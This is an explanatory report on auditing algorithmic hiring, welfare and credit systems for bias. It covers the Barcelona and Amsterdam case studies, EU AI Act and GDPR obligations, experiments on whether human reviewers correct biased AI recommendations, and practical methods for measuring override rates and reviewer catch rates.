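Overall, women were hired at about the same rate as men. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates varied with the kind of job.

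| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The differences in full-time jobs and in the two higher salary bands were statistically significant. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. They also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average. Women's figure was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, and significantly lower in 12, so the gap was not only due to men and women working in different sectors.

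Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of overall hiring rates would have wrongly cleared the system. The finding of equal hiring is less secure than the shortlisting results because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions, so its record of who was hired is probably incomplete.

### What the Barcelona data cannot explain

The data don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so the audit cannot compare equally qualified men and women. The agency also doesn't record analysts' keywords or their reasons for a shortlist. Any gap could therefore come from the candidates, the platform or the analyst.

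Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose the matches. But an analyst might pass over a candidate for a full-time job if their profile lists a preference for part-time hours, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges in the limitations section that applicants' characteristics may explain some of the differences.

Some of the figures also need checking against the original file. Men's shortlisting rate is 11.89% overall but no higher than 9.45% in any salary band. Either candidates for vacancies with no recorded salary did much better, or the two calculations use different sets of records. The paper also reports that 0.077% of non-EU candidates reached an employer, but it gives the size of that subgroup as 242, and 0.077% of 242 is only about 0.2.

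Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, less than a third of the rate for men. The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on about ten shortlisted entries, some of which may belong to the same person. None of the 285 entries reached an employer. Even at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, only one or two would have, so the zero is weak evidence of discrimination.

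The absence of anyone aged 55 or over is also hard to interpret. Galdón-Clavell describes it as structural exclusion but acknowledges that an age limit in the dataset or a cleaning rule could have caused it. Discrimination usually leaves a few people in the data, so the complete absence of this age group from nearly half a million records is quite likely due to a data cut-off. The agency could settle this by counting how many people aged 55 or over have registered.

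Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and used its own method. An EU research project funded the work. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, a service that audit companies could sell. These ties are a reason for someone else to repeat the calculations, especially given the inconsistencies.

### Changes over time

Barcelona's results also changed from year to year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more candidates were competing for each vacancy.

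Halving everyone's rate would alone halve the gap, to about 3.3 points. The gap fell further because women's rate changed relative to men's. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. The data do not show why, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of a new model or a deliberate attempt to correct the gap.

The ratio of 0.758 for full-time jobs combines all these years. It could hide a severe disparity in 2017 and near equality in 2022, just as a figure for several jobs can hide differences between them. An auditor should report each year separately, with its number of cases.

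### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias, corrected it and tested it again on live cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts this with Rotterdam, which had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

The model, Smart Check, was meant to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a real problem in a higher share of them. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and payments may be late during an investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and no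 direct information on gender, nationality or age.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the results, with no consequences for the applicants. Officials chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures from the same results.

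| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

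To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. When the city tested the new version, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. But the difference between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. A disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not looked for, also grew.

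The city then claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes this claim and gives no results from the pilot.

During the pilot in spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

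Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a relative difference of 22%, z would be about 1.8, just short of statistical significance. These rates are illustrative, because neither account of the pilot gives a significance test. All the error figures also depend on staff judgements about which applications deserved investigation, which the city admitted were subjective.

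Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers assessed the same applications as the model during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, however, the model had fully replaced them, which left the city with no current human results for comparison. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals that the city calculated, because privacy law prevented access to individual cases. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

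In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Project manager Paul de Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve it, but de Koning conceded that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating. Groot Wassink later told the council that a pilot with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

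A committee representing welfare recipients had opposed the project since 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. When the city stopped the project, caseworkers went back to choosing cases, and the bias that the city had found among them remained. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, criticised the decision for this reason. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

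### What monitoring should record

The gaps in these three cases suggest what an organisation should record for each application or claim.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it | Gap in the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Job or type of decision, and employer or office | Results for each job separately | Earlier pymetrics figures combined all positions |
| Searches and filters, and the people they excluded | Whether some groups never reach a reviewer | Barcelona Activa does not record whom the platform leaves out |
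| Relevant qualifications and experience | Whether similarly qualified people get similar results | Missing in Barcelona |
| Model version, threshold and settings | Whether a gap began with a change to the system | Barcelona's changing gap has no known cause |
| Staff decisions and the reasons for them | Whether staff widen or narrow a gap | Missing in Barcelona |
| Final result | Whether an early gap persists | Unknown for pymetrics, incomplete for Barcelona |
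| Group membership and its source | Selection rates, and the range that missing data allow | No recorded race for about 60% of pymetrics applicants |

Systems that choose people to investigate need two further kinds of evidence. Staff should check a random sample of the cases that the model did not flag, because otherwise nobody will find the errors it missed. If the model replaces human judgement, staff should also keep assessing a random share of cases without seeing its output, so that the organisation can tell whether a change in the results comes from the model or from a change in who applies.

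### How often to check the results

The right interval for reviewing outcome records depends mainly on the number of cases. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a month would need about four months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. A large benefits agency might need only a few days of data.

In practice, the organisation can count the results every month and run the planned test once there are enough cases. It should start a new count after a change of model, threshold or procedure, so that results from the old and new versions do not mix.

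Repeated tests increase the risk of false alarms, so the organisation should decide in advance which results will lead to a closer look and which will stop the system. Amsterdam tested its model carefully, but its staff and the responsible official still disagreed about what to do with a bad result.

Deployers also need to keep records long enough for the comparison. The AI Act requires them to keep automatic logs for at least six months. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's information site, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may set a different one. A deployer that deleted everything after six months could not supply the data for an annual audit or a five-year comparison like Barcelona's.

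### Who holds the data under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, they must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article sets no interval for this monitoring and does not mention selection rates or any other comparison between groups.

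Most of the data on results belong to the deployer. Under Article 72, the provider's data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but this wording does not by itself oblige an employer to hand over its hiring results. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority.

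In Barcelona, neither the agency nor the vendor had complete information. The agency had the shortlists but could not see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates or whether the vendor had tested for bias. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies demand access to documentation, test results and operational data before they buy a system. A contract should also state which results the deployer will send back, how often and in what form.

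Article 4a bans passing on sensitive data, which complicates the exchange, but an employer could send the provider only totals for each job and model version. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers. Lighthouse Reports suggests this as a model for auditing public systems, though the method requires some trust in the body that runs the calculations.

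The monitoring plan will be part of the provider's technical documentation. *Article 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template by 2 February 2026. The amended Act instead requires it to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin for hiring, credit and benefits systems.

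It is less clear when Article 72 itself formally starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But those three sections contain both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements the provider must monitor compliance with, so Article 72 can have little practical effect on systems listed in Annex III before 2 December 2027.

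Some disparities are visible only to a vendor with many clients. An employer can calculate its own selection rates, but it cannot know that an applicant it turned down has also failed at nine other companies that use the same software. Article 72 does not explicitly require providers to look for such disparities. The researchers who studied pymetrics want legislators to consider giving independent researchers a right of access to such data, as the EU already does for very large online platforms. They also fear that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

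## Experiments on human oversight

Many organisations use software to recommend decisions and rely on the person who decides, such as a recruiter or caseworker, to correct its bias. Outcome records show the combined results of the software and the reviewer. An auditor needs an experiment to learn whether the reviewer notices wrong recommendations, because in ordinary work nobody knows at the time which ones are wrong. Testing the model alone won't show this either, because, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out, the people who receive a model's output differ in how sceptical they are and how much freedom they have to disagree.

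A reviewer can protect an individual, such as a qualified applicant whom the tool marked down for a career gap. They might also notice that the tool keeps marking down women with career gaps, and report it. The pattern is much harder to notice, since a recruiter who handles 30 applications may see only two or three such cases.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

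- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, also called automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match, with exceptions for policing and border control.

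Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources, according to the AI Act Service Desk. Adding a reviewer does not release anyone from these duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports the Commission's view that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision.

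Neither article states how many errors a reviewer must catch, and a reviewer who is well aware of the risk of over-reliance can still rely too much on the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for effective oversight and that testing compliance will be complex. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for later guidelines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard under the Act by October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

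A deployer can therefore produce a reviewer's name, job description and training certificate but have no evidence that the reviewer has ever caught an error. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports repeatedly seeing gaps in their evidence on Article 26, partly because some deployers think compliance is the vendor's job.

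### The Joint Research Centre's experiment with professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals correct biased advice. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually performed.

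The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. For the hiring decisions, performance was the number of sums an applicant had solved in five minutes. For the lending decisions, each applicant had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and had decided how much to pay back.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

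About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third with advice from a fair model and a third with advice from a generic one. Those with advice saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. For example, the generic model might show two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told the group using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Few reviewers at work get such a clear warning, so the experiment gave human oversight a good chance to succeed.

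The professionals followed the two kinds of model equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the overall grades differed most, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Advice did not improve their choices. Applicants chosen with the generic model had solved 59.9 sums on average, compared with 59.1 for those chosen without a model. Always following the model would have raised the average to 64.8, but that gain is probably exaggerated because the models had been trained on the same pool of applicants they graded.

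Despite this low reliance, the model's bias still affected applicants. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, they chose men more often and Italians less often. The fair model reduced the bias against men but left the preference for Germans in place, because it did not grade nationality and so its advice did not counter that preference.

The research team's publications differ on how far the generic model changed the results for women. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* states that a bias against men turned into a bias against women. In the full report's more cautious detailed analysis, the bias against men shrank overall, and a bias against women appeared among male professionals. The finding on Italian applicants is the same in both.

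The professionals had also stated their preferences before they began, and these affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or none. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

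### The University of Washington's experiment with CVs

Reviewers followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each screening, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The four qualified candidates all had men's names, so the experiment covers race but not sex.

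Participants did their first screening without advice. The researchers then showed them simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The table gives the estimated share of screenings in which participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

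| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severe, they went against the AI in only 9% to 15% of screenings. Even among participants who considered the recommendations poor, the probability of favouring White candidates was 44.6 percentage points lower when severely biased advice favoured the other group for high-status jobs than when there was no advice.

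Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures unconscious links between ideas such as race and status and is common in workplace bias training. These participants chose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job up to 13% more often. None of the separate comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such training helps.

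The experiment may overstate how readily reviewers accept bad advice. The candidates were about equally good, so a participant short of time lost nothing by using the AI to break a tie. Each participant also saw severely biased advice only once and had little chance to recognise a pattern.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why one found about 55% agreement and the other up to 90%. The European professionals saw short lists of characteristics, on which the applicants really differed, and earned more for choosing well. The Americans read full CVs under time pressure for a fixed payment. In both experiments, biased advice shifted people's choices toward the bias. An auditor therefore can't treat frequent disagreement with a system as evidence that reviewers are correcting its bias.

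### How officials depart from risk scores

Reviewers can also add bias by overriding the system more often for one group. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without a cash payment the default recommendation for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Staff at the Dutch student finance agency also widened the gap between groups when they chose whom to check.

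One possible cause is that people trust a recommendation more when they already agree with it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen that found this among front-line officials. A reviewer with this bias would tend to accept errors that fit a stereotype they hold and question correct recommendations that contradict it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

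Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people usually cannot. The requirement then gives false reassurance and helps an agency justify a system it might otherwise have had to abandon. If the system causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision.

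Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification before an agency could adopt the system.

New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates Green's concern, because an employer that regards its tool as one input among several can skip the audit without checking whether recruiters ever disagree with the tool. The AI Act is less open to this criticism because adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. But the Act could still encourage false confidence if regulators accept a written oversight plan as proof that oversight works.

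### Conditions under which reviewers improve decisions

The best reply to Green is that reviewers do catch errors when they have the means to. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a US child-protection hotline where a technical fault had made the software display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information that the software lacked, such as what the caller had said. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

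In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat failed oversight as a design problem. They accept that oversight can create an illusion of control if reviewers have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. In their view, reviewers must be able to recognise when action is needed and to take it, and oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Five conditions matter most, though the evidence for some of them is thin:

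- **Time.** Wilson and colleagues chose four minutes to imitate the pressure of real screening. They did not test a longer period, so their results can't show how much extra time would help.
- **Authority.** The hotline staff could depart from the score. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission for every change may stop asking.
- **Information.** Reviewers need facts that the system lacks. An explanation of the score may not be enough, since the European professionals could see that the generic model gave men better grades.
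- **Training.** Reviewers need guidance on when to override and feedback on their past decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test this remedy.
- **Incentives.** Every professional in the European experiment earned more for choosing well, so the results can't show whether such pay helps. Even with it, those who decided alone did not do significantly better than random choice. At work, a target for the number of cases completed would discourage careful review.

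Green's demand for evidence still applies, because the hotline study shows only that some reviewers can catch errors in some conditions. A deployer has to show that its own reviewers do.

Even excellent reviewers see only one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate reviewing individual outputs from monitoring results over days or weeks, and they treat fairness between groups as part of the monitoring. An auditor should check that someone is responsible for each task.

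### What override rates and review times can show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. For example, a reviewer who changes 20 of 1,000 recommendations has an override rate of 2%. A low rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is passive.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones changed | Correct ones changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 |
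| Poor system, passive reviewer | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Good system, poor reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 |

To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know how many recommendations were wrong. The random sample of cases that staff assess without seeing the system's output can help estimate this. Where a staff assessment differs from the system's output, a second person can examine the file.

An accurate system also makes passive review more likely. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* cites research by Mosier and Skitka in which people came to trust accurate automation, and those who trusted it more were less likely to notice its failures. For example, a reviewer who has rightly accepted 2,000 recommendations may also accept the first bad one after a software update.

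The auditor should calculate override rates for each group and in each direction. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 400 men and 400 women, and the recruiter overrides the recommendation for 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The override rates are 10% and 5%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.7). The recruiter may be favouring men, or the tool may have wrongly rejected more of them. The applicants' files and the recruiter's recorded reasons can help the auditor tell which, but many organisations don't record reasons, as with the analysts in Barcelona. The auditor should also count the people whom the tool recommended and the recruiter rejected.

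A reviewer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of two minutes for each. System logs usually record how long each review actually took. If a reviewer spent under ten seconds on half of the three-page files, they cannot have read most of that half properly. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was doing something else. The auditor should also compare how much effort it takes to accept the system's recommendation and to override it. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a written explanation and a manager's signature, the procedure discourages overrides.

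### Testing the power to stop the system

A reviewer who can change one decision may have no way to stop a system that is making the same mistake in hundreds of others. The auditor can test this with a drill in which a reviewer reports a simulated fault. The auditor then records who has to approve a shutdown, how long it takes, and what happens to the cases in the queue.

The auditor should also check what happened after past overrides. Managers may have reversed them, or given poor appraisals to staff who made many. The auditor should interview reviewers without managers present, because these interviews can reveal informal pressure that the written policy omits.

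### Inserting known errors among real cases

An auditor can test a reviewer most directly by inserting wrong recommendations among real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. The auditor builds these cases from old files whose correct result is well established, changing the identifying details and reversing the recommendation. Some errors should be obvious and others subtle. To compare groups fairly, the auditor can give different reviewers the same file with either a man's or a woman's name, so that the errors are equally hard to spot.

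Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. The organisation must remove the test cases before they affect anyone. Otherwise, a test case could take an interview slot from a real applicant. The organisation should also spread the test cases over several weeks, because a sudden run of strange recommendations would make reviewers unusually alert.

Suppose the recruiters at a company review 500 recommendations, including 50 inserted errors. In each error, the tool recommends rejecting a suitable applicant.

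| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Caught | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Missed | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The recruiters missed 70% of the errors. The 95% confidence interval for the overall catch rate is about 19% to 44%, so even at the upper end, recruiters would leave more than half of such errors uncorrected.

The catch rate needs to be compared with the override rate for correct recommendations, because a recruiter who overrode 30% of all recommendations at random would also catch about 30% of the errors. Suppose the other 450 recommendations were correct and the recruiters changed 27 of them, or 6%. They were then five times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a correct one, which is evidence of some skill. A reader could not infer this skill or the 35 missed errors from the total override rate of 8.4% (42 of 500).

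Human review could create a serious difference between men and women even when the tool makes equal numbers of errors for each sex. If the tool wrongly rejected 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women in a year, these recruiters would leave 60 of the men and 80 of the women rejected.

But 25 errors per group is too few to establish this. The z value for the gap is 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The test would need about 80 errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 20%. The auditor should also report how many recruiters took part, because if one person reviewed all 50 errors, the result describes that person and not the company's oversight.

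The organisation should set the required catch rate beforehand, based on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm a missed error causes. If the tool wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 suitable applicants, a 30% catch rate still leaves 35 of them rejected. An employer might improve the tool instead of the review.

To test whether anyone notices a pattern, which individual errors cannot show, the auditor can insert a batch in which each of the tool's recommendations is defensible but people with career gaps are consistently ranked slightly lower. The auditor then checks whether a reviewer, or whoever monitors the totals, reports the pattern. The results of these experiments apply only to routine review, because when a rejected applicant asks for a second look, the reviewer already knows that the decision is disputed and may read the file more carefully.

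## Explanations, complaints and appeals as evidence

A refused applicant may know something that is missing from the software's data and that the reviewer doesn't know, for example that she repaid a debt years ago. Complaints and appeals reveal such facts. But the case files cover only people who learned of the decision, understood it and thought a challenge was worth the effort. The auditor therefore has to check each step a person must get through to complain before drawing conclusions from the number of complaints.

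In an invented example, a bank refuses Ana a loan because its model gives her 52 points and the cut-off is 60. She lost 12 points over a debt she has repaid but a credit agency still lists as unpaid. The table shows the steps for challenging the refusal.

| Step | Record that would prove it works | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the bank used a model | The dated notice, as applicants saw it, for each case in a random sample | Thousands of refusals and almost no questions |
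| Getting reasons | The letter, and a rerun of the model without the factor it names | The score hardly changes when the auditor removes the stated reason |
| Correcting data | The old and new values, their dates and a new score | The bank corrects the file but the refusal stands |
| Reaching a person who can change the result | The reviewer's authority, the new facts they considered and their reasons | The reviewer can only confirm the score |
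| Appealing outside the bank | The ruling, and a search for others with the same problem | The bank settles one case and changes nothing else |

Some people never get the chance to ask for an explanation, complain or appeal. Candidates who never appeared in search results on Barcelona Activa's platform received no refusal, so they had nothing to question.

### When a score counts as a decision

Ana's rights in the EU depend partly on whether the decision was automated. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank could try to avoid it by arguing that an employee signed the refusal, and a credit agency could argue that it only supplied a score.

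In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it generally lacks the information.

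The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must provide the same rights, along with measures to prevent discriminatory effects. The court left the German judges to decide whether SCHUFA had a valid exception.

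The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", so override logs can become legal evidence. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below the cut-off, the score probably determines the outcome, even if an employee signs the refusal letter. If the bank refuses only 55, Article 22 is much less likely to apply. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose score determines which applicants a recruiter sees, but the judgment concerns only credit agencies.

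### What the reasons must contain

If Article 22 covers the decision, Article 15 gives Ana a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much information that is.

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her meaningful information, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

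The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible.

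A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. An auditor who finds that a company refused requests on this ground should ask whether it ever sent the material to an authority or court.

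Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers to explain certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, including decisions in which people take part. The deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty covers systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

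Article 86 has several limits, as the text in Osborne Clarke shows. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. It sets no deadline for the explanation and gives no right to a new decision. The right probably does not apply if the provider has concluded that its system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, Article 86 depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so people can hardly rely on it before 2 December 2027.

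In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, usually within 30 days. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

| Right | What Ana could get | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|
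| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The logic of an automated decision and, usually, a human review | Much of this, if a person really weighed her case |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A right to have the decision changed |
| US credit law | The main reasons for the refusal | A right to a human review |

None of these rights entitles a person to know how the bank treated other people. A woman who learns that she lost points for a career gap still doesn't know that three times as many women as men lost points for the same reason.

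### Changes under negotiation in 2026

The EU may soon amend the GDPR through a second part of its Digital Omnibus, in which the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the article's prohibition in principle. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, no longer contained the change.

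The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the court has interpreted it.

The dispute over access requests could matter as much. Organisations want to refuse people who abuse the right, for instance by offering to withdraw a request in return for money. In EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the data protection authorities accept that aim but object to treating a request as abusive because it has a purpose other than data protection, such as a rejected applicant's wish to find out whether they were discriminated against.

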